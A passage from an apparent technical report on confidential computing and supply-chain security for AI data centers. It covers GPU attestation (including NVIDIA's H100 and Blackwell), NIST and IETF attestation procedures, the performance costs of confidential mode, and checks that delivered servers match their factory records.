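The driver is the easiest omission to overlook. NVIDIA's documentation refers to "driver" measurements, but according to a reply on the company's developer forum, these cover the firmware that the driver sends to the GPU, not the driver itself, which runs on the host. A user in the thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, had assumed that the measurements were hashes of the driver, but the check still passed after the user loaded a modified one.

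This matters because the driver negotiates the keys that protect data on its way to the GPU. The host has to provide the missing evidence, and two Linux features mentioned in the thread can help. IMA hashes files when the system opens them, and dm-verity checks a disk's contents against known hashes. Either one is useful only if the host's measurements show that it was on and correctly configured.

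The GPU's measurements also leave out customers' programs, model weights and training data. These arrive through the driver after start-up, and NVIDIA couldn't publish expected hashes for every customer's code and data. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a confidential AI system in which a verifier assumes that the GPU is in an expected state if every measurement is correct. That state consists of the GPU's firmware and configuration.

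Two companies could rent identical servers, one to answer customers' questions with a small model and the other to train a large new one. Their GPU reports would contain different random numbers, signatures and device identities, but all the firmware measurements can be the same. The reports wouldn't show which company did the training, how long it took or which data it used.

Software on the host can fill part of this gap. Bartock and colleagues note that a chain of trust can continue past the operating system to applications and files. A program could hash a file of model weights, extend a TPM register with the result and then load the weights onto the GPU. A verifier could then confirm that the program had read that file, provided the program itself was genuine, but not what the GPU did with the weights afterward.

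Training is harder to attest than running a finished model because the weights change at every step, leaving no expected hash to compare them with. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) describes proposals for *workload certificates*, in which a chip would sign a statement that particular code and data had produced a model. These proposals still have unsolved technical problems, and current GPU attestation is not a substitute for them.

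### AMD's accelerators and Google's TPUs

A smaller AMD product, the Alveo MA35D video processing card, answers SPDM requests for firmware measurements, according to Xilinx's *SPDM Attestation* (AMD bought Xilinx in 2022). The documentation lists five commands, none of which fetches a certificate or sends a challenge. A verifier would therefore need another trustworthy way to get the card's public key before it could rely on a signature from the card.

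The MA35D's documentation doesn't cover AMD's Instinct GPUs, which compete with the H100 and its successors. An equally detailed public list of measurements is hard to find for those GPUs or for Google's TPUs. AMD and Google helped start Caliptra, whose design includes DICE, but their involvement doesn't show that a particular accelerator contains Caliptra. Customers who rent TPUs don't control the surrounding machines, so they depend on Google to provide any measurements. Before relying on either company's attestation, a customer should ask for the list of measured components and a sample report.

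### Measuring while the server runs

A verifier can ask for a new signed report at any time, but the measurements in it may be old. If a GPU hashed its firmware at start-up three weeks ago, a report signed today may contain that same hash. *GPU Claims* calls the values in a report "runtime measurements", but that phrase alone isn't evidence that the GPU hashes its firmware again while it's running. The GPU also records some security events and errors, but an attack that triggered none of them could leave that record unchanged.

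Runtime measurement means hashing something after start-up, either again or for the first time. In an example from Regenscheid and Scarfone, an administrator sends a computer a random number. Code in a protected mode of the processor then hashes the UEFI firmware in flash, checks that the write protection is still on, and signs the results and the number. This could reveal a change to the flash without a restart. IMA adds to this because it can record a program that someone starts weeks after the server boots.

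Both methods examine stored code, so they can miss an attack that exists only in memory. Hashing the code in memory would find some of these attacks, but not *return-oriented programming*. Bartock and colleagues explain that the attacker overwrites the addresses that tell a program where to continue, making it jump among short pieces of its own code. The approved code is unchanged, so its hash is still correct. One defense, which tries to stop the attack rather than record it, is a *shadow stack*, a second copy of those addresses, which the processor compares with the first.

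A monitor that checks every ten minutes also has a good chance of missing malicious code that runs for two minutes and then removes itself. The monitor itself needs protection from the software it watches.

These problems are harder on an accelerator, where the owner usually can't install a monitor beneath the manufacturer's firmware. Gu and colleagues mention SAGE, a 2023 research system that starts a dynamic chain of trust on a GPU and uses a protected program on an Intel processor to check it. SAGE doesn't require changes to the GPU's hardware, but NVIDIA's commercial design doesn't include it.

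NVIDIA instead tries to prevent some changes after start-up. In confidential mode, a firewall hides most of the GPU's control registers from the host. Gu and colleagues tested this on an H100 by reading the registers' whole 16 MB address range, four bytes at a time. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a value other than zero or an error. In confidential mode, the share fell to 0.02%, or 1,042 locations. NVIDIA hasn't published what all of those locations do, so the researchers couldn't tell whether leaving them open was safe.

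## Check the evidence remotely and decide what to allow

A measurement is useful only if someone compares it with the expected value and acts on the result. An operator with 1,000 servers can't do this by hand, and a customer who rents a server may never see the machine. Both need a procedure that works over a network and doesn't require them to trust the machine they are checking.

### Attester, verifier and relying party

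The usual vocabulary comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. Its *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines three main roles. The *attester* is the device that produces evidence about itself. The *verifier* checks the evidence and issues a result. The *relying party* uses the result to decide, for example, whether to send the device confidential data. The manufacturer usually supports the verifier by vouching for the device's signing key and publishing reference values.

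IR 8320 has its own names for most of these:

| IETF term | IR 8320 term | Example in an AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Server with a *trust agent*, a program that collects and sends its measurements | A server and its GPUs |
| Verifier | *Attestation service* | A service that the operator or the chip maker runs |
| Reference values and the verifier's policy | *Allowlist* | A list of approved GPU firmware |
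| Relying party | Orchestrator (assigns work to servers) or key broker (releases keys) | A customer's key server |

The trust agent is ordinary software, so an attacker may control it. Like a compromised BMC, a compromised agent can only withhold a signed report, not alter it.

One organization can have several roles. In IR 8320's main example, the cloud operator writes the allowlist for its own servers. If the operator also runs the attestation service and shows customers only the results, customers have to trust the operator to report them accurately. A customer who wants independent evidence needs the signed reports and a verifier that the operator doesn't control.

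### The procedure in six steps

Suppose a hospital wants to send patient data to a rented server with an NVIDIA H100. The steps below follow the account by Gu and colleagues of how a verifier checks that GPU:

1. The verifier sends the GPU a fresh random number, or *nonce*, so that the operator can't replay an old report.
2. The GPU signs the nonce and its measurements with its attestation key and returns them.
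3. The verifier checks the chain of five certificates that connects this key to NVIDIA. Two come from the GPU and three from the driver. The verifier replaces the last one, the root certificate, with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
4. The verifier asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates, for instance because someone has extracted a key.
5. The verifier reads the driver and start-up firmware versions in the report and downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions. It checks NVIDIA's signature on the values, then compares them with the 64 measurement records in the report.
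6. The hospital, as the relying party, applies its own policy and decides whether to send the data.

NVIDIA's verifier does the certificate checks before it requests the report, but the order doesn't affect the result.

The fifth step can pass a GPU with old, vulnerable firmware unless NVIDIA has withdrawn the reference values for that version. This is because the report determines which reference values the verifier downloads, so the old firmware can be compared with its own values and match. The hospital's policy should therefore set a minimum firmware version as well as requiring a match.

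A match also doesn't show that the GPU is the one the hospital rented. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that checks laptops before they join its network. It may want to admit only the laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. The equivalent for GPUs is a list of individual device identities.

A signed timestamp could replace the nonce, but many TEEs lack a trustworthy clock. For large fleets, a central service can instead send the same new identifier to every device and verifier at regular intervals, so verifiers don't have to store a separate nonce for each request. With all three methods, the device's state can change immediately after it signs.

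The evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the *passport model*, the device sends it to the verifier, gets a signed result back and presents it to relying parties. In the *background-check model*, the device gives the evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. With the passport model, a device can show the same result to several relying parties, but that result gets older. A background check gives a current answer, but it may reveal details of the device to the relying party and requires the verifier to be available each time.

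### Place work on trusted servers

IR 8320 describes two main uses of an attestation result. One is deciding where programs may run. The attestation service labels servers in the database of an orchestrator such as Kubernetes or OpenStack. A customer's job can then require a "trusted" label, and the orchestrator will run the job only on servers that have it.

Operators can also use the allowlist to quickly retire old firmware. If an operator removes a version from the list, every server running it fails its next check. This is useful after a security fix, but the operator needs to know how many servers still run the old version. If 600 out of 1,000 do, removing it could leave only 400 available for new jobs.

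A label is only an entry in a database, so an attacker who controls the orchestrator could add it to any server or ignore it. The label may also be out of date, because a server whose firmware is altered after it passes a check keeps the label until the next check.

### Release keys only after attestation

The other use is harder to bypass. The customer encrypts a program or its data and keeps the key in a key management system. A *key broker* in front of that system releases the key only to a server that meets the customer's policy. If the orchestrator sends the job to the wrong server, that server can't decrypt the files.

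However, the broker can't take a key back. If a server fails a check an hour after receiving a key, the customer can refuse it new keys and encrypt future data with a different key, but the server may already have copied the data it decrypted.

The basic design in IR 8320 doesn't stop a server's administrator from reading the released key in memory. Bartock and colleagues address this in the 2023 draft IR 8320D. Their prototype delivers keys, such as a web server's private key, to a TEE made with Intel SGX, which isolates part of one program. Two virtual machines in a NIST laboratory managed the system, and the server with the TEE was in an Intel laboratory.

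The TEE creates a new key pair and puts a hash of the public key in its signed report. The broker encrypts the secret with that public key, so only that TEE can decrypt it. If the report did not contain this hash, a malicious administrator could forward the TEE's genuine report with their own public key, and the broker would send them a secret they could read.

### Draft IR 8320E: release the key to an AI model

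Bartock and colleagues apply the same idea to AI in draft IR 8320E, from May 2026. The owner of a model encrypts it, uploads it to a cloud, and releases the key to a virtual machine that has passed attestation. The draft has four stages:

- Stage 0 sets up a virtual machine in a TEE.
- Stage 1 sets up the attestation service that will check the machine's reports.
- Stage 2 sets up the relying party, including its policy for releasing the key.
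- Stage 3 runs the whole process, from attestation to using the decrypted model.

The appendices give instructions for a prototype on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The virtual machine uses Intel TDX, which isolates a whole virtual machine rather than part of a program. Intel's Trust Authority is the verifier and Intel's Key Broker Service is the relying party. In Stage 3, the workload creates a key pair and includes the public key in its attestation request. Trust Authority checks the report and returns a signed token. The workload sends the token to the broker, which compares it with the policy and requests the model's key from a separate key management system, which can apply its own policy. The broker then encrypts the model's key for the workload, which decrypts the model and runs it.

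**The prototype attests only the host processor's TEE, not a GPU.** Its model uses eight facts about a patient, such as age and blood glucose, to predict whether the patient has a high risk of diabetes, and is small enough to run without a GPU. The draft is a useful template for key release, but it doesn't show how to include an accelerator, which is harder.

The sample policy is also weaker than the text suggests. According to the text, the broker releases the key only if the TEE's firmware and other trusted components are up to date, but the setting that enforces this is "false" in the printed policy. The policy also doesn't list an expected measurement of the virtual machine or its software. As printed, it would apparently accept any genuine TDX virtual machine, whatever program it ran.

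Other shortcuts make the demonstration easier to run. In the sample output, the broker runs on the same virtual machine as the workload it is supposed to assess, and the workload doesn't check the broker's certificate. A company that adapts the prototype should move the broker to a system it controls, turn on both missing checks and require specific measurements. The draft calls the process both "passport" and "background check", but in the IETF's terms it is a passport, because the workload sends the token to the broker.

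### Combine the reports from the host and the GPU

A GPU's confidential mode depends on a TEE on the host processor, so the customer needs evidence about both. But two valid reports don't show that the GPU and the host processor are connected to each other.

Suppose a dishonest operator has two servers. Server A runs the customer's virtual machine in a genuine TEE, but its GPU is in ordinary mode, so the operator can read the GPU's memory. Server B has a GPU in confidential mode with approved firmware. When the verifier sends a nonce, the operator gets one report from the processor in A and another from the GPU in B. Both reports have valid signatures and the right nonce. If nothing else links the two reports, the customer might release a key to the virtual machine in A, which would send its data to A's unprotected GPU.

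NVIDIA's design closes this gap with encryption keys. According to Gu and colleagues, the driver inside the virtual machine opens an SPDM session with the GPU, and the two agree on a shared secret. They derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic, including 32 keys for the H100's eight data-copying engines. The driver encrypts data before it leaves the virtual machine's protected memory, so a different GPU that the operator put in the path wouldn't have the keys to read it. Software in the virtual machine can also wait for the GPU to pass attestation before marking it ready for work.

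The customer can trust the connection only if they can trust the software that makes it, because a modified driver could open a session with one GPU and hand over a report from another. The GPU's report identifies the driver version, but its measurements don't cover the driver's code on the host. The customer must therefore rely on the host's report to show that the virtual machine started an unmodified driver and the right checking program. The policy for the host should include expected measurements of that software, which the policy in IR 8320E lacks.

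Intel (2026) offers combined attestation for TDX virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs. Its client program collects separate evidence from the virtual machine and the GPU driver. Intel's Trust Authority service checks the virtual machine's evidence, sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA, and puts both results in one signed token. According to Intel's documentation, the GPU can be "local or remote", so the token isn't enough to show that the GPU is in the same server as the processor.

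A virtual machine could make the link more explicit by including a hash of the GPU's report in its own signed report. This would resemble what Birkholz and colleagues call a *composite device*, in which a lead attester collects evidence from the other parts and reports on how they fit together. *C8s* (2026), a design for running containers in confidential virtual machines, includes the GPU's evidence in a combined report for each server and bases trust on the host processor. Even then, the verifier needs to know that trustworthy software on the host collected the evidence from the GPU it actually uses.

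For a server with eight GPUs, the policy should also check how many GPUs the request included and which model they are. Intel's token can contain results for up to eight GPUs and one overall result, but an overall pass covers only the GPUs in the request. The model matters because "confidential mode" doesn't give the same protection on every generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or its NVLink traffic with other GPUs, so protected traffic between H100s has to go through the host. Blackwell GPUs added encryption for both memory and NVLink.

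A correctly attested pair can still reveal some information. Gu and colleagues intercepted the commands between the driver and an H100 and found that their contents and the status replies were encrypted, but most of the surrounding details, such as markers for the next command to read, were not. A malicious host might use these details to follow what the GPU was doing, or change them to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. The researchers also found that the time a transfer took could reveal its size. Checking against reference values can't detect these problems, because the GPU is running the firmware that NVIDIA approved.

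### Who runs NVIDIA's verification service

NVIDIA runs three cloud services for attestation, together called the Attestation Suite. The Remote Attestation Service checks evidence and issues signed tokens. The Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service publishes reference values. A third service reports whether NVIDIA has revoked a certificate. Customers can use these services with their own key broker. For GPU containers, NVIDIA documents a setup in which a broker called Trustee, running somewhere the customer trusts, sends evidence to the Remote Attestation Service and releases secrets if the result meets the customer's policy.

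A customer can also run the verifier locally, but this gives only partial independence:

| Part of the check | Who supplies it | Can the customer do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the GPU's report | The GPU | Yes, with a local verifier |
| Root certificate | NVIDIA | The customer can keep a copy but still has to trust NVIDIA |
| Revocation status | NVIDIA | No |
| Reference values | NVIDIA | The customer can check NVIDIA's signature but can't derive the values from secret firmware |
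| Decision to release data or keys | The customer | Yes |

Intel's documentation confirms that a local verifier still gets reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA. This is a problem for data centers that are deliberately cut off from the internet. A customer could save signed reference values in advance, but saved revocation data would soon be out of date.

NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends the cloud service over local checking. A good argument for the service is that NVIDIA keeps the reference values outside the customer's systems, so an attacker who takes over those systems can't change them. The service helps a customer who distrusts a cloud operator, but not one who distrusts NVIDIA, because NVIDIA makes the GPU, issues its certificate, signs the reference values and runs the service that checks the evidence against them.

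Using the RIM service also gives NVIDIA the customer's IP address and certificates that uniquely identify each GPU, according to the service's privacy notice. NVIDIA could probably learn from regular requests roughly when and where a customer was using particular GPUs.

If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel's combined service issues no token by default, even if the host's evidence is fine. A long delay can also cause the nonce to expire. Intel recommends that customers build in retries and get a key for NVIDIA's service, because NVIDIA doesn't guarantee availability without one. Under NVIDIA's terms (2025), the free version for research and development comes "AS-IS" and without enterprise support.

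Expiry dates can also cause failures. In Intel's sample token, the certificates for the reference values expire in late 2027, while the GPU's own certificate expires at the end of the year 9999. In practice, an identity like this GPU's lasts until NVIDIA revokes it, so the revocation check is especially important.

Reference values for other parts may come in other formats. The IETF is developing a common format called CoRIM, but it was still a draft in early 2026, when IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* listed version 10. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes network device files that follow version 6 of the draft. An operator checking a whole server should test whether its verifier can read every supplier's files before relying on them.

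### What confidential computing costs

Encryption takes time, so an operator needs to know how much confidential mode slows a server. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* gives the most detailed recent figures. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs with confidential mode on and off, on one server with Intel TDX and eight B200 GPUs.

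| Job | GPUs | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Running a 72-billion-parameter model, with software fixes | 1 | Usually under 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Running an 8-billion-parameter model, without the fixes | 1 | 34–39% |
| Running a 229-billion-parameter model, well configured | 4 | 1.5% |
| The same model | 8 | About 3% |
| Training | 8 | 10–13% |

The large performance losses on a single GPU in confidential mode come mostly from the way ordinary software sends it work. Each command from the host took about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which would add about 2.2 milliseconds per step. The measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79, and throughput fell by a third. Combining many commands into one avoids most of this delay. Software fixes also prevent a second delay, in which the GPU waited while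 the host copied each result.

Encrypting traffic between the GPUs is harder to avoid, and it reduced the speed of direct transfers by 11% to 18%. Training slows down more than running a finished model does, because training needs constant communication. The loss also varied with the length of the answer in one series of tests on eight GPUs, from about 14% for short answers to about 1% for long ones.

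Loading a model also takes longer. In one test, the speed of copying data to a GPU fell from 51.6 to 3.5 GB per second. At those rates, filling a B200's 183 GB of usable memory would take 52 seconds instead of 4. Another test reached about 10 GB per second, so the delay may be shorter. The delay should matter little if a model stays loaded for days, but more if the operator often switches models.

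Asad and Grunseid didn't measure attestation time, virtual machine startup time, or traffic between servers. If a loss of 10% to 13% also applied to a training cluster of 8,000 GPUs, it would be equivalent to losing 800 to 1,040 of them. An operator might accept a 3% loss when serving customers' requests but hesitate to accept 10% to 13% for training, unless a customer or regulator required it.

### False alarms in a large fleet

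Even if attestation works perfectly on one server, missing or outdated reference values can make it hard to use on many. The following example is invented, with these assumptions:

- The operator has 1,000 servers. Each has 20 devices that produce evidence: eight GPUs, eight network cards, two NVSwitch chips, a BMC and a TPM.
- Each of the five types has two approved firmware versions in service, because updates take several weeks. The verifier therefore needs reference values for ten versions.
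- The verifier checks every device once a day, which makes 20,000 checks.
- A server can't receive new work if any of its devices fails.

Suppose a small share of devices, r, have genuine firmware but fail because the verifier's reference values are stale. If these failures are spread at random, the expected number of servers that fail is 1,000 × (1 − (1 − r)^20).

| Share of devices with stale values | Devices that fail | Servers that fail |
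|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5% | 100 | 95 |
| 1% | 200 | 182 |

Even an error rate of 0.5% would keep almost a tenth of the servers from taking new work. If an engineer needed 15 minutes for each device, investigating the day's alarms would take 25 hours. If two other devices really had malicious firmware, only 2 of the 102 alarms would be real. Staff who had found nothing wrong with the first 50 devices might well stop looking.

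In practice, the failures would probably be clustered. If the operator tried a new GPU firmware version on 50 servers before loading that version's reference values, all 400 of their GPUs would fail. That is 2% of all devices, but the failures would affect only 50 servers, compared with about 332 if they were spread at random. The cause would also be easier to diagnose, because all 400 GPUs would report the same unexpected values just after a planned update.

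The operator can prevent this by loading the new values before the first update and removing the old ones after the last. Both versions pass until the old values are removed, so an attacker could restore the old version without causing an alarm. The operator should keep this period short if the update fixes a serious vulnerability.

The policy also needs to cover checks that the verifier can't complete. If NVIDIA's service were unreachable for an hour, treating every GPU as compromised could stop the whole fleet, but assuming they are all healthy would give attackers a reason to block the service. A reasonable middle ground is to let existing jobs continue but release no new keys.

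The most dangerous shortcut is to clear an alarm by adding to the allowlist whatever value the devices report. 400 GPUs could also report identical unexpected values if an attacker had used the operator's update system to install malicious firmware that the GPUs accepted. The operator should add a value only after finding it in a file that the manufacturer has signed.

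## Check that the hardware arrived as it was built

A server can pass every attestation check even if some of its parts were replaced after it left the factory. If someone replaces a GPU in transit with another genuine GPU of the same model, running approved firmware, the new GPU's report will have a valid signature and the right measurements. To detect the swap, the buyer needs a trustworthy list of the parts the manufacturer installed.

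NIST's SP 1800-34 shows how to create and use such a list. In its terms, a delivered device has *integrity* if it is genuine and any changes to it were authorized and expected. *Provenance* is the device's history from creation to ownership, including changes to its components.

### Manage the supplier and test the machine

A separate document, SP 800-161 Rev. 1, covers how to choose and supervise suppliers. It divides the work among three levels of an organization. Executives decide how much supply-chain risk to accept, managers apply that decision to their parts of the organization, and the staff responsible for particular systems carry it out. The guidance explains how to assess suppliers, which security requirements to put in contracts, and how to keep records of provenance. NIST wrote it for federal agencies but recommends much of it to private organizations.

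An operator buying AI servers could require by contract a signed list of parts, prompt notice if a signing key leaks, and notice before the manufacturer changes a component's supplier. These terms are easiest to get before the operator pays. SP 1800-34 covers only what the buyer can check electronically, mainly after the machine arrives.

NIST connects the two documents with an invented case. A company buys replacement servers from a reseller it has used before and rushes to install them on nights and weekends. The servers turn out to be 25% slower than the old ones, and they send traffic to foreign addresses where the company has no business. Some of the parts are counterfeit, and the servers contain malware. The company considers three responses:

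| Response | Increase in cost | Reduction in impact |
|---|---|---|
| Improve traceability | 20% | 10% |
| Require more information about provenance | 20% | 20% |
| Choose another supplier | 40% | 80% |

The company chooses the last two options. SP 1800-34 helps with provenance information, while changing supplier has four times the effect. The figures aren't reliable as estimates, though. The case multiplies a 30% chance by a 40% chance and rates the result as high risk, but the product is 12%, already below the company's 25% limit.

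### What the manufacturer records

The list of parts is usually a *platform certificate*, which the manufacturer signs for a particular computer. It follows a format from the Trusted Computing Group.

An attacker could copy a signed list to another computer, so the manufacturer ties the list to the original computer's TPM. Each TPM contains a unique *endorsement key*, and the company that made the TPM issues a certificate for that key. The platform certificate identifies that certificate as its holder. In one of NIST's examples, an HP test authority signed the platform certificate, the holder was a TPM from Infineon, and the listed components included an HP chassis.

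A verifier can then test the connection by encrypting a random secret with the TPM's public endorsement key and asking for the secret back. Only the TPM with the matching private key can decrypt it. If someone has copied the platform certificate to a computer with a different TPM, that computer fails the test.

When Dell assembles a server, the server's BMC creates a key pair and signs a request for a certificate, which Dell's factory then issues. The certificate lists the server's components and includes the identities of the BMC and the TPM. When the server arrives, Dell's tool challenges the BMC to prove that it has the private key. If the BMC fails this check, the tool stops before comparing any components.

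### The machines in NIST's demonstration

NIST worked with nine partners. Dell, HP Inc., Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), Intel and Seagate supplied hardware. The National Security Agency supplied HIRS, a free prototype that checks platform certificates. Eclypsium supplied a firmware scanner, and Archer and IBM supplied software for inventories and alerts.

| Hardware | Where the record is | Tool for checking it |
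|---|---|---|
| Dell and HP laptops | A partition on the laptop's disk | HIRS |
| Lenovo and HP laptops that Intel supplied | Intel's web portal | Intel's AutoVerifyTool |
| Server with an Intel S2600WT-family board | Intel's web portal | Intel's TSCVerifyUtil |
| Dell PowerEdge R650 server | BMC | Dell's Secured Component Verification |
| HPE ProLiant DL360 server | Secure storage on the server | HPE's Platform Certificate Verification Tool |
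| Three Seagate 18 TB drives | Each drive's firmware | Intel's TSCVerifyUtil |

NIST's lists differ on some of the laptop models, but none includes an accelerator. Intel's laptop tool reads the processor, memory, power supplies, drives and network devices, among other parts, but not GPUs.

The Seagate drives are the closest to an accelerator because each one can prove its identity. The Intel tool checks the drive's certificate, has the drive sign a challenge and gets back signed hashes of its firmware, much as in an SPDM exchange. Ideally, the buyer would compare those hashes with values that Seagate published. In the demonstration, Seagate instead gave the values to the project team, and Intel's tool included them.

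### What the buyer checks

A buyer's check of a new machine has five main steps:

1. The administrator connects the machine to an isolated network. Most of the test machines then started from a separate operating system on that network, although Intel's laptops ran the test in their own copy of Windows, which an attacker might have altered.
2. The administrator gets the platform certificate and checks the manufacturer's signature. This requires the manufacturer's root certificate, which should come directly from the manufacturer.
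3. The tool confirms that the machine's TPM is the one in the certificate.
4. The tool lists the components it finds and compares them with the certificate.
5. Eclypsium's scanner looks for unexpected or outdated firmware.

If the machine passes, the administrator adds it and its components to the company's inventory.

The company can repeat some of these checks once the machine is in use. In the demonstration, the company's device-management software reran the component comparison on laptops and raised an alert if it failed. For servers, the continuing checks mainly covered firmware, so an AI company that wanted to detect a later GPU swap would have to arrange repeated component checks itself.

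NIST simulated component swaps in several ways. When the staff gave Intel's tool a parts list from another machine, the check failed, as it should have. A platform certificate from another machine also failed. To test HIRS, they changed the virtual hardware of a virtual machine, and the software detected the change. These tests show that the tools can compare a machine with its record, but they are weaker evidence that the tools would detect deliberate deception by a supplier.

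NIST says the demonstration was not a comprehensive security test or a red-team exercise, and it did not cover changes to the operating system. HIRS is for testing and development, not production use, and NIST advises companies to try the methods in a test environment and expect gaps.

### An example with eight accelerators

Suppose an operator orders a server with eight GPUs. The manufacturer signs a list of its parts, but someone replaces the fifth GPU on the way to the data center. (This example and its serial numbers are invented.)

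| Part | Factory record | Found on delivery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | T-20 | T-20 | Match |
| BMC | B-31 | B-31 | Match |
| GPUs 1 to 4 | G-101 to G-104 | G-101 to G-104 | Match |
| GPU 5 | G-105 | G-962 | Mismatch |
| GPUs 6 to 8 | G-106 to G-108 | G-106 to G-108 | Match |

If G-962 is a genuine GPU, it may work perfectly and pass attestation. A factory worker may have used it to replace a faulty GPU after the manufacturer signed the list. But G-962 could also be stolen or damaged, or an attacker could have opened and modified it. The operator should keep the server isolated and ask the manufacturer which GPU it shipped.

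A more careful attacker could make the replacement report the serial number G-105, and the comparison would pass. To catch this, the factory record should also include the identity in each GPU's certificate, and the buyer should ask each GPU to sign a challenge. The replacement would fail this check because it can't sign with the original GPU's key.

### A legitimate replacement

Nine months later, GPU 2 fails and a technician replaces G-102 with G-340. The next component check fails, because the factory certificate still lists G-102. The operator could get a whole new certificate, but the Trusted Computing Group's format also allows a *delta certificate*, which records only the changes:

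- Original certificate: platform certificate for this server
- Removed: GPU 2, G-102
- Added: GPU 2, G-340

The verifier reads the original certificate, applies the change and expects G-340. Later delta certificates can record further repairs. The manufacturer signs the original certificate, but the machine's owner generally signs the delta certificates. Anyone else who relies on the list therefore has to trust the owner's record of every change since the machine left the factory.

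Before signing, the operator should confirm that the repair took place, check the new GPU's identity with its manufacturer and compare its firmware with the reference values. Signing just to clear an alarm is as dangerous here as it is with an allowlist. Operators may have many of these certificates to sign. If 3% of GPUs needed replacement each year, an operator with 1,000 such servers would replace 240 GPUs, or almost five a week.

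NIST also tried two methods in which someone other than the owner signs the new record. In the first, an administrator uploads the new list of parts to Intel's platform, which generates new certificates. This worked on Intel's laptops. In the second, for Dell servers, a Dell technician creates the new list with special tools and Dell signs it. Both methods give outsiders better evidence, but the owner depends on the manufacturer for each repair.

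The operator should also erase the old GPU, G-102, if possible and remove its identity from the list of approved devices. *Hardware Security Failure Scenarios*, by Mell and Bojanova (2024), includes a scenario in which an attacker reads sensitive information from discarded hardware that nobody had properly erased.

### What current accelerators support

In 2022, NIST expected DICE and SPDM to extend these checks to components inside the machine. NVIDIA's GPUs now support SPDM and have an identity similar to the one DICE creates. Much of the technology therefore exists, but connecting each GPU to the factory's record of a particular server is harder.

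| Step | What the GPU supports | What else the buyer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the GPU is genuine | A signed report and certificates that lead back to NVIDIA | NVIDIA's root certificate and revocation service |
| Show which GPU it is | A unique identifier | A signed list of the GPUs that the manufacturer shipped |
| Check its firmware | Signed measurements | NVIDIA's reference values |
| Compare the whole server with its factory record | Evidence about the GPU only | The server maker's certificate and tool |
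| Record a replacement | The new GPU's identity | A delta certificate or a new certificate from the server maker |

The first three steps work best on GPUs that support confidential computing. For the last two, a buyer should ask the server maker whether its platform certificate includes the GPUs, the switches between them and the network cards. Dell's tool, for instance, detects changes only to components listed in its certificate. A check against a certificate that covers only the motherboard tray would not detect the swap in the example.

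Other accelerators may support less. A buyer of AMD's MA35D video card, for example, would need another way to carry out even the first step.

Operators may also want to issue their own identity to each device after it passes inspection. According to CHIPS Alliance, Jeff Andersen of Google and Fabrizio Damato of AMD were due to present a method for setting up device identities over SPDM at an October 2026 conference. A certificate from the operator could simplify later checks, but it would be only as reliable as the inspection before it.

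### What these tests can't detect

The table compares five things the buyer might find in the fifth GPU's slot. It assumes the factory record includes the GPU's identity as well as its serial number.

| What is in the slot | Serial number | Signed challenge | Firmware measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original GPU | Match | Pass | Match |
| Another genuine GPU of the same model | Mismatch | Wrong identity | Match |
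| An imitation with the original's serial number | Match | Fail | No valid signature |
| A device with a copy of the original's key | Match | Pass | The attacker can forge them |
| A GPU with a malicious circuit from the factory | Match | Pass | Match |

The last two can pass everything. A component that has no key is a further problem, because the buyer can check only its label.

**Copied identities.** In one scenario that Mell and Bojanova describe, an attacker removes a chip's packaging and layers and reads its secret keys with an electron or X-ray microscope. This would probably destroy the chip, and if each chip has a unique key, it would reveal only that chip's key. The method therefore suits an attack on a valuable target better than mass counterfeiting. A thief who got a manufacturer's database of private keys could copy many chips' identities.

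Manufacturers can make copying easier to detect by keeping a registry of chips' public keys. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* describes an attestation service that receives such a registry from the manufacturing process. The service can reject a key that isn't in the registry, but a copied key would pass this check. Detecting the copy would require other evidence, such as the same GPU appearing to work in two data centers at once.

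**Components that cannot prove their identity.** A power supply or memory module may report a serial number but have no private key to prove it. The comparison can detect a mistake or a careless swap, but not a part that reports a false serial number. Software also cannot list a small device that someone has soldered to a board if the device doesn't respond to the server's requests. To find it, the buyer would have to open the server and compare the board with photographs or X-rays of a known good one.

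**Malicious changes in design or fabrication.** Checking a chip's identity and platform certificate doesn't reveal a malicious circuit that the manufacturer doesn't know about. The chip came from the right factory, so the manufacturer gives it an identity as usual, and the certificate is correct. Firmware measurements don't reveal the circuit either, because it is in the hardware.

Someone could make such a change in many places. According to ACM Queue (2020), a chip company can have more than 16,000 suppliers around the world, and attackers could modify hardware without the manufacturer or its customers knowing. A malicious circuit can't simply be patched like a software flaw.

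### NIST's list of hardware failures

Mell and Bojanova wrote NIST's IR 8517 to show the many ways in which chips can fail. They started from a public catalog of hardware weaknesses and described 98 scenarios, each with how an attacker could exploit a weakness, where it typically occurs and what damage it could do. Most concern design flaws rather than deliberate sabotage, but several bear directly on delivery checks:

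| Weakness | Possible result | Why a delivery check might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code can change the registers that hold boot measurements | Altered boot code runs undetected | The GPU reports the expected measurements |
| One of the design blocks in a chip is untrustworthy | An attacker compromises the whole chip | The block is part of the genuine chip |
| Blocks inside a chip lack secure, unique identities | An attacker gains access to other blocks | The certificate identifies the chip, not its blocks |
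| Debug connections have logic errors | Someone at an assembly and test plant gets sensitive information | The theft happens before the chip is finished |
| A chip isn't in its production configuration | Debugging lets an attacker bypass checks | The list of parts is still correct |

Attestation may reveal the last one on an NVIDIA GPU, because the evidence includes whether debugging is on. Buyers therefore have a good reason to combine the component comparison with attestation.

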